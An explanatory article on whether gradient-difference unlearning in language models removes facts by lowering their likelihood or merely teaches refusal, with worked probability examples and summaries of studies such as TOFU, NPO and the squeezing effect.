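# Whether gradient-based unlearning removes facts by lowering their likelihood or teaches refusal

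## What are gradient-difference unlearning and refusal training?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses part of what it learned and keeps the rest. One reason to want this for language models is privacy law. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's data protection regulation and California's privacy act, which give people a right to have their data deleted. Other reasons are copyright, since models can recite books, and the worry that a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the offending documents would be a clean solution, but it is far too expensive for large models, so researchers look for cheaper ways to adjust the trained model.

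Gradient difference, one of the simplest of these adjustments, trains the model to do badly on the text it should forget and to keep doing well on other text. Refusal training teaches the model to answer "I don't know". The two can look alike, since neither model gives the fact when a user asks for it. The dispute is over whether gradient difference removes a fact by making it improbable or is only an indirect way of teaching a model to decline.

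### Probabilities, loss and gradient steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities add up to one, so lowering one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens already written. The likelihood of a fact is this product for the tokens that state it.

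A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to that token. For example, if a model assigns "1948" a probability of 0.9 after the text "The World Health Organization was founded in", the loss is about 0.11, treating "1948" as a single token for simplicity. If the probability fell to 0.01, the loss would rise to about 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For longer answers, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) averages the loss over the answer's tokens.

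The model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its scores. The gradient tells us how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Each step of gradient descent adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and ordinary training repeats this step many times. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights in the opposite direction, which raises the loss and makes the text less likely.

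### The two objectives

Both methods need a forget set, which holds the content the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds data on which its performance should not change. The retain set matters because the same weights encode many facts. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent by itself, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and it produced gibberish.

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, puts the two sets into a single loss and runs ordinary descent on it:

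Loss = −Loss(forget set) + α × Loss(retain set)

The minus sign turns descent into ascent on the forget set. The coefficient α sets the weight of the retain set, and with α = 0 only gradient ascent is left. Deeb and Roger (2024) use this form in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They adjust α until the model forgets as much as possible with a tolerable drop in performance elsewhere. Maini and colleagues fix α at 1 and draw one random retain example for every forget example.

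Both papers credit the method to Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, although that paper does not contain the formula. Its own method trains a separate temporary network for each task that a user may later want forgotten, and deletes the network on request. The paper also gives a strict definition of unlearning and warns about methods that merely make a model worse at something. Both the definition and the warning are relevant to gradient difference.

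*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), argues that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path instead of retracing the one they took in training, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact. The survey rejects the usual argument for the minus sign, which is that training lowered the loss on the forget set, so raising it again should roughly undo that training.

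Refusal training needs no minus sign. Maini and colleagues take each question in the forget set, replace its answer with one of a hundred variants of "I don't know", and minimise

Loss = Loss(retain set) + Loss(forget questions with "I don't know" answers)

They list refusal training as "preference optimization" because they first tried a method from that family, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. That method was unstable, so they used plain gradient descent on refusals instead.

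On the WHO question, gradient difference lowers the probability of "1948" without specifying a replacement. Refusal training raises the probability of "I'm not sure" and has no term for "1948", so the true year becomes less likely only because the refusal takes its place at the start of the reply. Gradient difference has no refusal in its objective, which is clear from the formula without an experiment.

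The formula does not settle what kind of model comes out, though. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, point out that the loss puts no constraint on the tokens other than the target, so the probability that "1948" gives up can go anywhere. "I don't know" is one of the places it could go, particularly in a chat model that already knows how to decline. (Their own use of "refusal" is different again: it covers systems that detect a forbidden question at the moment of use and leave the weights alone.)

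Two other unlearning methods are included for comparison. Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, is a version of gradient ascent in which the push on an example weakens as its likelihood falls below what the original model gave it. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). RMU pushes the model's internal activations towards a fixed random vector on forget text and keeps them near their original values on retain text (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025).

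### Removal, suppression and refusal

Suppose that a model, asked whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949, used to answer 1948, which is correct, and after further training no longer does. Removal means that its weights no longer carry any information about which of the two years is correct. Suppression means that the model no longer gives the year in ordinary use but its weights still hold it, so another prompt, a probe or a little more training could recover it. Refusal is a behaviour in which the model replies that it does not know or declines to answer. A model that refuses may be suppressing the fact, and refusal training would be an obvious way to cause this. The fact may also have been removed, in which case "I don't know" is accurate.

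Deeb and Roger give removal a formal test. Imagine that a coin toss had decided the year of the WHO's founding and that all the training data followed the toss. Call the answer Y. A developer trains a model on that data, which yields weights θ, and then applies an unlearning procedure U. The procedure has removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Two training runs may still end in different weights, because training involves chance, but the weights must not differ because the answer differed. At zero, someone who holds the weights and has every tool and unlimited time still cannot beat a coin toss. At one bit, the most that a yes-or-no question allows, they can always tell. Deeb and Roger restrict the test to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Anyone who knows roughly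 what the WHO is can rule out its having begun a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to erase that.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so experimenters estimate it from how often they can recover the answer. The definition is still useful because it catches a failure that behaviour alone would hide. If gradient ascent lowers the likelihood of "1948" so far that the model always ranks the true year below the false one, the model never states the fact, but anyone who knows about the unlearning can always identify the true year by picking the one ranked last. The mutual information is still a full bit. We call this pattern anti-knowledge.

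Liu and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers. One method they compared is designed to make the model as wrong as possible on the data it should forget. On a test with scrambled handwritten digits, the outputs of models treated this way were an average distance of 0.49 from those of models that had never seen the forgotten task, whereas the outputs of the latter were only 0.06 from one another. An observer could easily tell that the treated models had once learned the task. Gradient difference also rewards being wrong, and its forget term has no built-in stopping point.

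A different standard compares the unlearned model with a retrained reference model, one trained from the start without the forget set. Liu and colleagues define exact unlearning as producing weights with the same probability distribution as retraining would. This standard is often stricter than removal, because it covers every trace of the forget set and the condition of the whole model, while removal concerns one fact. But meeting either standard doesn't guarantee meeting the other. If the WHO's founding year also appears in the retain set, the retrained model will contain that fact, and so will any model that matches it perfectly. Conversely, overwriting a model's weights with random numbers removes the fact completely, but the result doesn't resemble any retrained model.

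Experimenters usually compare outputs, because comparing distributions of weights would take many training runs. Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each forgotten question by dividing the average length-adjusted probability of several wrong answers by that of a reworded correct answer. They then use a statistical test to check whether the ratios from the unlearned model and the retrained one could come from the same distribution. When they asked models to forget 1% of the data, none of their four baselines, including gradient difference and refusal training, passed at the 5% level. Some models passed on larger forget sets, but they had become unusable. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model that outputs gibberish can also score well, because it may give right and wrong answers equally tiny probabilities, as a model that never saw the fact might. They therefore always report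 the score alongside a measure of general usefulness.

Shankar and colleagues use the term "true forgetting" only when an unlearned model is equivalent to a retrained one, and they conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves it. This does not by itself show that any particular fact is still in the weights, since a damaged model would also differ from a retrained one.

### The benchmarks

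Unlearning studies often use four test sets. TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Experimenters first give the model extra training on all of them, so they know exactly where each fact came from, and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. RWKU, which Jin, Cao and colleagues published in 2024, tests the harder task of forgetting real people, whom the model learned about in its original training. WMDP, from Li and colleagues, contains multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Experimenters mostly use it to check that a model has kept its other abilities, although Deeb and Roger also use parts of it as material to forget.

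WMDP and MMLU offer four options per question, so blind guessing scores about 25%, which is the baseline for most of the results on forgetting. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 test questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), and guessing on a set of that size lands within about two and a half points of 25% in 95% of cases. A model can reliably score well below that range only if something in it tracks the right answer.

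### What each hypothesis predicts

The definitions lead to different expectations about the same model. In the table, a forced choice is a question with four years as the possible answers and no option to decline. Further training means training on other forgotten facts, not on the WHO question itself, because that would teach the answer again.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of "1948" | Free answer | Forced choice | After further training |
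|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Level with comparable wrong years | A guess, or an accurate "I don't know" | 25% | Stays at 25% |
| Suppression through lowered likelihood | Far below the original model's, perhaps below that of wrong years | A wrong year or gibberish | Near 25%, or below it | Climbs back towards the original score |
| Suppression through learned refusal | Low at the start of a reply, high once the reply already reads "The WHO was founded in" | "I don't know" | Well above 25% | Climbs back towards the original score |

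The middle three columns can show whether gradient difference produces a model that refuses. They are poor at showing whether the fact is gone, because a model that has lost the founding year and one that only gives it a lower likelihood may both answer wrongly and score 25%. Only the last column can distinguish the two, and only if the score recovers after training on unrelated facts, which means the weights still held the answer. If the score stays at chance, the fact may be gone, or it may be stored somewhere this training did not reach. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method that hid each fact in a separate part of the network could pass their test with every fact still in place.

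## How does gradient difference lower the probability of a fact?

Gradient difference has two terms, and only the forget term pushes the fact's probability down. To see how it does so, suppose for the moment that training could change the model's logits directly. Let p be the probability of the true token, so that the loss on it is −log p. Let η (eta) be the step size, a number the developer picks that scales every change. The probabilities must add up to one, so the loss depends on all the logits, including those of tokens that appear nowhere in the forget set. Differentiating the loss with respect to each logit and stepping uphill gives

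Change in the true token's logit = −η × (1 − p)

Change in any other token's logit = +η × (that token's own probability)

Zhang and colleagues use the same derivative to analyse a simple classifier. The true token's logit falls by exactly as much as the other logits rise in total, and the logits of tokens that were already more probable rise more.

### A worked example

Suppose only four tokens can follow the question about the WHO's founding year. "1948" starts with a probability of 0.80, "1949" with 0.12, "1945" with 0.05, and "I", the first token of "I don't know", with 0.03. With η = 1, one step lowers the logit of "1948" by 0.20 and raises the others by 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. We get the new probabilities by multiplying each old one by *e* to the power of its logit's change, then rescaling them so they add up to one. The later rows of the table come from repeating the step.

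| Steps of ascent | "1948" (true) | "1949" (runner-up) | "1945" | "I" (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.110 | 0.059 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.917 | 0.048 | 0.022 |

In the first step, the probability of "1948" falls by 0.050. About 69% of that goes to "1949", which held 60% of the probability outside the true answer, and 11% goes to the refusal token, which held 15%. These differences compound because a token that gains probability gets a larger increase at the next step. By the fourth step, "1949" is more likely than the true year. By the seventh, it has nearly all the probability, and the refusal token has fallen below its starting probability. The true year now ranks last of the four tokens, which is the start of anti-knowledge.

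Gradient ascent can make a refusal more likely, but it doesn't specifically favor refusals. The only property of the tokens that affects the update is their starting probability. If "I" had started at 0.12 and "1949" at 0.03, the refusal would have finished at 0.917. Only measurements on real models can show how often a refusal becomes the most likely answer.

From the same starting point, refusal training runs descent on "I", which raises that token's logit by 0.97 and lowers each of the others by its own probability. After one step, the refusal has a probability of 0.134 and "1948" has 0.607. The true year's probability has fallen by 0.193, almost four times as much as under gradient ascent with the same step size. Refusal training changes the logits more because the gradient is larger for a refusal the model finds improbable than for an answer it is confident about. A drop in a fact's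 likelihood therefore doesn't show, by itself, which method caused it.

### Real updates change shared weights

This is an idealisation, because training changes weights that the model uses to produce the logits for every question. A training step therefore can't change only the four numbers above.

The classifier in Zhang and colleagues' analysis represents each input as a vector x and each possible answer as a vector of weights, and an answer's logit is the inner product of the two. A step of ascent on x adds a multiple of x to each answer's weights. If x has length one, the logits for another input x′ then change by the amounts given above multiplied by the inner product of x and x′. The logits for x′ don't change if the two vectors are at right angles, because their inner product is zero, but if they point in similar directions, forgetting x also causes the classifier to partly forget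 x′.

A language model is far more complicated, because its vectors change as its weights do. But by the same logic, a step that lowers the probability of "1948" in the WHO question may also lower it as the answer to other questions, or lower the probability of other facts about the WHO. Most of the disagreement over whether gradient ascent works is about how much of this spillover there is.

The optimiser also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, which rescales updates so that doubling the whole loss leaves the steps about the same size. With such an optimiser, the forget term's strength relative to the retain term has more effect than its absolute strength.

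### Ascent has no stopping point

Each step of ordinary training raises the correct token's logit by η(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and η is the learning rate, so the steps shrink towards zero as p approaches one. Gradient ascent lowers the logit by the same amount, so its steps grow as p falls. With η = 1, a step takes 0.20 off the logit at p = 0.80 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. The loss −log p has no maximum, so ascent has no built-in stopping point. It keeps lowering the true year's probability even after that probability has fallen to the level of comparable wrong years, which is where it would be in a model that had never seen the fact.

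In practice this leaves very little time to stop training. Zhang and colleagues applied gradient ascent, with and without a retain term, to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that had learned the fictional authors in TOFU. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, both versions came closest to a retrained reference model at the sixth gradient step and then got drastically worse. With 5% or 10% to forget, neither ever passed the statistical test of resemblance to the retrained model. The researchers also found no pattern in the best time to stop, which varied from case to case.

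Their remedy, NPO, multiplies the gradient for each forget example by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

Here p is the probability that the current model gives the whole answer, p_ref is the same probability for the original model, and β > 0 sets how quickly the weight fades. At the start p equals p_ref, so W = 1 and NPO takes the same first step as gradient ascent. As p falls, W shrinks towards zero, because the top of the fraction does so while the bottom stays at p_ref^β or more. For a one-token answer that starts at 0.80, with β = 1 and η = 1, the pushes on the true token's logit compare as follows.

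| Current p | Push under gradient ascent | NPO weight | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The push under NPO first grows and then shrinks toward zero. It shrinks more slowly when β is smaller. With β = 0.1, the weight at p = 0.008 would still be about 0.77. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

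NPO slows the fall but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a two-class logistic model whose forget examples are nearly unrelated to one another. Under gradient ascent, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO it grows with the logarithm of that number. They think some drift of this kind is probably unavoidable in any method that tries to reverse training, and that its speed causes the damage.

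The fading weight also doesn't make the probabilities of all the facts in a forget set fall at the same rate. Shao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *BalDRO*, tracked individual TOFU examples during NPO and found that ones with similar starting points soon drifted far apart. A developer who keeps training until the slowest examples are forgotten will push the fastest ones much too far, and one who stops early will not remove the slowest ones. BalDRO concentrates each update on the examples that remain most likely, and the paper reports that adding it to NPO improved resemblance to a retrained model by more than 20% on TOFU.

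### What the retain term does

The retain term runs ordinary gradient descent on retained text, so it raises the probability of each retained token by the same rule, under which the push shrinks as the probability nears 1. If the model already gives a retained token a probability of 0.99, the push toward that token is only 0.01. The term therefore does almost nothing at first and starts to correct the model only after the forget term has done some damage to its predictions on retained text.

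The retain term also cannot hold the forget term back indefinitely, because the retain loss cannot go below zero while the forget loss has no upper limit. Suppose that α = 1 and that ascent cuts the probability of a forgotten answer from one in a thousand to one in a million. The forget loss rises by 6.9. In the combined objective, this would offset an increase in the retain loss from zero to 6.9, the loss of a model that gives every retained token a probability of 0.001. Training need not produce this outcome, but the combined objective would be unchanged if it did.

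The retain term doesn't supply a replacement for the fact either, but it can indirectly affect what the model writes instead. Zhang and colleagues trained NPO with retain weights from 0 to 5 on the task of forgetting 10% of TOFU. General usefulness rose throughout. To the researchers' surprise, resemblance to the retrained model also rose until the weight reached 2, then began to fall. They guess that the retain term preserves sentence structure while the forget term targets the particular facts, so the model writes a fluent answer in the usual form with the wrong name or date. This plausibly explains why retained text steers models towards confident wrong answers, but the experiment used NPO rather than gradient difference and didn't test the explanation.

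Gradient difference can fail to lower a fact's probability when the forget and retain sets overlap. If the sentence "The WHO was founded in 1948" is in both sets with equal weight and α = 1, the forget term pushes its likelihood down exactly as hard as the retain term pushes it up. The two terms cancel, so training on the sentence neither removes the fact nor protects it. Exact duplicates are easy to find and delete, but partial overlap is harder to avoid, since a retained article on the history of public health can support the same fact in other words.

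### Does ascent move towards the retrained model or away from it?

Two papers reach opposite conclusions about gradient ascent, and both support them with proofs. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) argues that statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set can make ascent worse than doing nothing. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that a single step of ascent can produce very nearly the same result as retraining.

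The argument against gradient ascent starts with forget sets drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without those examples has not seen them, so its accuracy on them should be close to its test accuracy. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that the probability of a gap of ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of forgotten examples. With 1,000 examples, the probability of a gap of at least five percentage points is at most about 1.3%. After unlearning a random photograph of a cat, an image classifier should still recognise the cat, because it learned to do so from other cat photographs. Using ascent to make it fail on that photograph moves it away from the retrained model.

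I doubt that this argument fully applies to isolated facts. Nobody can infer a fictional author's birthday from other authors' birthdays, so a retrained model would predict it poorly, and lowering its likelihood at first brings the unlearned model closer to the retrained one. The argument is then an objection only to pushing the likelihood below that of a guess.

The second argument, which is harder to answer, concerns logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a penalty on large weights and an exponential loss in place of the usual one. In the extreme case, every example in the dataset carries the same information about a single weight. Deleting some of the examples and retraining leaves that weight unchanged, since the remaining examples carry the same information. According to the paper's formulas, the gradient-difference objective drives the weight to zero. Stopping early doesn't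 help, because even the first step moves the weight away from its retrained value. With more than one dimension, the result holds for a range of forget-set sizes that depends on how strongly the examples correlate.

The same paper gives a small example of this cancellation. Fourteen data points sit at four locations, and the task is to forget two of the four points at one location. A classifier retrained without those two would get 11 of the 12 remaining points right. Under gradient difference, the ascent on the two points to forget cancels the descent on the two retained points at the same location. The classifier therefore fits its boundary to the other ten points and misclassifies those two retained points. More training on the retain set may not repair this, because the classifier has reached a different local minimum of the loss. A different balance between the forget and retain terms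 could fix this example, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that a similar counterexample exists for any balance.

Melamed and colleagues assume almost the reverse about the data. Their examples are vectors of roughly equal length and nearly at right angles to one another, as random vectors in a space of very many dimensions tend to be. They study a linear classifier and a network with one layer of trained neurons, each of which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through (a ReLU). They also assume that training has run long enough to come close to a solution of a particular optimisation problem, that of separating the two classes by as wide a margin as possible. For the linear classifier, this means that the weights are nearly a sum over the training examples:

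w ≈ λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λₘyₘxₘ

Each x is an example, each y is its label (+1 or −1), and each λ measures how much that example contributed. A step of ascent on one example subtracts a multiple of its yx from the weights. With the right step size, that multiple equals λ, so the step removes the example's term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. Because the examples are almost at right angles, this hardly changes how the classifier treats the rest. The proof for the ReLU network follows the same plan, but its guarantee is somewhat weaker because neurons can switch on or off when the weights shift.

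The result depends heavily on the step size, and the right size differs from example to example. In a test with ten examples in 1,000 dimensions, the outcome got worse as the researchers moved away from the right size. The proof covers one step per forgotten example, or one combined step for several examples with a separate coefficient for each, and it includes no retain term. Gradient difference as people use it on language models takes many steps, with one step size for everything. For the ReLU network, "success" means only that the weights end up pointing in nearly the same direction as some approximate solution for the retained data. Melamed and colleagues describe this as a necessary condition for unlearning, and a retrained network could have arrived at a different solution.

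The two papers are compatible. In both, the effect of ascent on a retained example depends on the inner product between that example and the forgotten one. Ascent can remove the forgotten example without harming the retained one when the inner product is close to zero, but it damages what the two examples share when the inner product is large.

Language models seem to show both behaviours. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (2024), Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter translation model on English and German sentences and some strings of ten random characters. They then ran gradient ascent, without a retain term, on 512 examples at a time. Unlearning the random strings took more steps than unlearning ordinary sentences but barely affected translation. Unlearning the sentences quickly damaged translation. It also made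 similar training sentences less likely, though the researchers had not run ascent on them, and hardly changed the likelihood of similar sentences from outside the training data. Random strings are about as close as text gets to examples at right angles. Most facts that anyone would want a model to forget are made of ordinary words and are related to other facts, so I expect them to behave more like the sentences.

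In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones for each setting. Most settings either left the model nearly unchanged or broke it. When the forget set held just ten random images, some runs of plain ascent seemed to work, but finding them required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the results. On one forget set with 0.2% of the data, some runs that combined ascent with descent on retained images improved forgetting without breaking the model, using about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

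### Why frequent facts are harder to lower

Some facts are harder to unlearn than others, partly because they appeared more often in training. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 fictional biographies. The biographies of one group of people appeared ten times as often as those of the others. The researchers then ran gradient ascent with a retain term on questions about either the frequent group or an infrequent one, and tested the models by asking the questions and by having them complete sentences from the biographies.

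The two groups had similar accuracy on the questions. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both. But the model still completed the frequent group's biographies about 20 percentage points more often than the other group's. The gap between questions and biographies also widened with model size, as larger models stopped answering the questions but could still complete more of the biographies.

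Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, a language model whose training data is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared near each other in that data, and compared sets of facts whose typical counts differed by a factor of at least 100. When the model's general usefulness dropped by similar amounts, unlearning had less effect on the frequent facts. Where the model did stop stating them, it could still judge them true or false almost as well as before. This held for gradient ascent and for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison.

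It is less clear why frequency matters. The researchers hypothesise that the model holds a stronger "belief" in facts it has seen often, but their experiments measure the effect and not its cause. Under the logit rule, one possible mechanism is that frequent facts start closer to certainty, so ascent starts more slowly on them. With only two possible answers and η = 1, lowering the probability of a true answer below one half takes three steps from 0.80 and about 500 from 0.999. An optimiser that rescales its updates would narrow this gap, though perhaps not when the forget set mixes facts the model is more and less confident about.

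A slow start can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-2 models failed questions about both groups at about the same rate. The same knowledge survived when it was worded differently. A model that has seen a fact in many different sentences may store it in ways that a question-and-answer pair only partly reaches, in which case gradient ascent on the question would leave the rest unchanged. This is my reading, and the experiment doesn't test it directly. Cancellation by the retain set is a less likely cause, because the retained questions were about other people.

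## Where does the lost probability go?

The probability the fact loses goes to other tokens, and which tokens gain it determines what a user reads after unlearning. In the WHO example, nearly all of it went to "1949", and the refusal token ended with less probability than it started with. This is a small example of the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland (2025) describe in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

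### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland used the effect to explain why direct preference optimization (DPO) makes even the preferred answers less likely when it runs for too long. DPO trains on pairs of answers by raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. They argue that lowering the probability of an already improbable answer shifts probability from most of the alternatives to the model's currently most likely answer, which may not be the preferred one.

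The logit rule for gradient ascent shows why. Each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, but rescaling then takes something back from every token. For small steps, an alternative ends up with more probability than before only if its own probability is greater than

S − p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the token that ascent pushes down and S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the other tokens. At the start of the WHO example this threshold was about −0.14, so every alternative gained. As p approaches zero, the threshold rises towards S, and only the strongest alternatives can clear it.

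Suppose the true year has already fallen to 1% and ascent continues with η = 1. The threshold is now 0.33.

| Further steps | "1948" (true) | "1949" | "1945" | "1950" | "I" (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.580 | 0.226 | 0.113 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.677 | 0.185 | 0.083 | 0.055 |
| 4 | <0.001 | 0.877 | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.018 |

The probability of "1949" rises by 0.377, but at most 0.010 of that can come from the true year, which had no more probability left. The rest comes from the other alternatives, and the refusal token loses more than four fifths of its probability.

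*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the squeeze to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO has a factor that shrinks its updates once the model distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one, but according to the paper this factor is often too weak to control the push on the rejected answer. Gradient difference has no such factor. It also creates easy negatives, because the forget term keeps lowering a fact's probability after the fact has become unlikely.

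This four-line arithmetic leaves out the weights that different answers share. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), breaks down the effect of one training step on an answer other than the one trained on into a product of three factors: how far the model's prediction is from the training target, how similar the two answers are in the model's internal workings, and the normalisation that keeps probabilities adding up to one. Ren found that during ordinary fine-tuning on a good answer, rephrasings of it became more likely at first and less likely later, while ungrammatical strings lost probability from the start.

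By the same analysis, gradient ascent should have two opposing effects on a paraphrase of the forgotten fact. It should lower the paraphrase's probability because the paraphrase is similar to the original sentence, but normalisation should raise it because the paraphrase was already one of the likelier alternatives. Which effect is larger has to be tested by experiment.

### Likely answers gain first, and they resemble the fact

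In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment on TOFU, training the model to forget 10% of the dataset's fictional authors. They collected varied answers from the original model using beam search, which keeps several probable continuations at once instead of one. They sorted the answers into the most likely 20%, the next 40% and the remaining 40%, and tracked each band's log-probability during unlearning.

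The most likely band gained probability at first under both gradient ascent and NPO. Its probability stayed high under NPO but collapsed under gradient ascent as the updates damaged the model. So normalisation had more effect than similarity, at least early in training.

The researchers also asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate how close each answer was in meaning to the forgotten one. The most likely band scored highest. The model's answers after NPO scored only slightly lower, above the middle band and well above a retrained model's answers. In one case, NPO had cut the probability score of the original answer about an author's writing language from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still gave the same fact in different words, "She mainly writes in English."

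These curves show where the probability goes among answers that were already fairly likely. Beam search seldom returns improbable text, so even the lowest band is not a sample of everything the model could generate. The bands also group answers by likelihood, not content, so the curves can't show what happened to refusals.

### Pushing down the alternatives too

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose treating the model's own confident predictions, which they call its beliefs, as further material to forget. They tested two versions. BS-T works on single tokens and divides the downward push on probability between the true token and the tokens the model currently assigns the highest probability. BS-S samples whole answers that the model gives with high confidence and adds them to the forget set. With both versions, the log-probabilities of the forgotten answer and its likely neighbours fell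 steadily, without the initial rise.

BS-T may do less than its description suggests. Let λ be the share of the suppression applied to the model's most likely tokens. If those tokens hold nearly all the probability, the update to the logits is almost the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 1 − λ. Probability then still shifts toward the same runner-up, only more slowly. BS-S avoids this problem by running gradient ascent on the alternative answers themselves, and it scored better in most of the tests.

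The benefit depended on the task. The table shows the combined score for forgetting and general usefulness of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on TOFU.

| Share of authors to forget | Gradient difference | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

BS-S hardly improved on NPO when the forget set was large. It did better when the set was small, but stayed far from the retrained model. On WMDP's biology questions, gradient difference lowered accuracy to 27%, close to guessing, and BS-S lowered it to 26%. The two methods differed more in how much other knowledge the model kept. Its MMLU score was 54% after BS-S and 43% after gradient difference, compared with 58% before unlearning.

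Li and colleagues also report that their methods did better on the similarity ratings, but this result is hard to interpret. Under their published instructions, the judge gives a 5 for "identical meaning" to the forgotten answer, yet they count higher similarity scores as better forgetting.

In the paper's examples, blocking the paraphrases moved the probability to other attempts at an answer, and neither BS-T nor BS-S taught the model to decline. When asked what language the same author writes in, the BS-T model falsely named the Taiwanese dialect, and the BS-S model produced a long, partly ungrammatical sentence about "her commonplace language".

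### From the runner-up to random tokens

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning in two chat models, using questions about the private details of invented people. The method labeled gradient ascent in this comparison also includes ordinary descent on the retain set, so it is close to gradient difference, but it changes only the parts of the network that matter most to the forget set.

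In Llama 2, several tokens were plausible before unlearning. After NPO, the token that had been second most likely became the most likely. After gradient ascent, the probability was scattered over random tokens. The researchers describe these as two steps of one process, in which suppression first promotes the runner-up and then pushes down the new top tokens as well. But they inferred the order by comparing two models trained differently, rather than by following one model through both steps. The rise and collapse that Li and colleagues recorded under gradient ascent is better evidence for the sequence.

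The logit rule explains why the runner-up gains probability but not why it later collapses, since under that rule the strongest alternative never loses probability. The collapse must therefore come from effects of the shared weights. It probably happens partly because ascent lowers the probability of every token in every forgotten answer, including ordinary words such as "the" and "in" that are necessary for any fluent sentence.

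Gemma 2 behaved differently because it started with a single dominant token. Unlearning removed that token's dominance and left a much flatter distribution over random tokens. In this case, the logit rule gives the right result. If the true token has probability 0.999 and ten others have 0.0001 each, the ten start equal, so they gain equally and each ends with about 0.1.

A flat distribution seems to conflict with the Llama 2 outputs that Xu and colleagues print, which repeat the word "at" over and over. With plain gradient difference, that model's answers to the forgotten questions had a perplexity of 1.33. By the paper's definition, this corresponds to an average probability of about 0.75 for each token, far higher than a flat distribution would give. The model may pick its first meaningless token almost arbitrarily and then repeat it with high probability. Ren also lists loops such as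 "The capital of China is the capital of China" among the known failures of badly tuned preference training, so repetition isn't peculiar to unlearning.

### Paraphrases, inventions and gibberish

The kind of answer a user gets depends on how far unlearning has gone. Paraphrases appear under NPO, the gentlest method, whose gradient shrinks as unlearning proceeds. They occur when the exact wording has become improbable but the token that carries the fact is still the most likely one in some other sentence.

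A model can confidently invent an answer only if the correct token becomes less likely than another while the model can still write a sentence. Gradient difference produced several such inventions in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model that Li and colleagues tested. When asked for a novel by one fictional author, the model answered "The Village That Crumbled" instead of "The Village That Vanished". Only the last word changed, which is consistent with a runner-up token overtaking the correct one. When asked where another author sets his novels, the model named Dhaka, Bangkok and Paris instead of South Asia in general.

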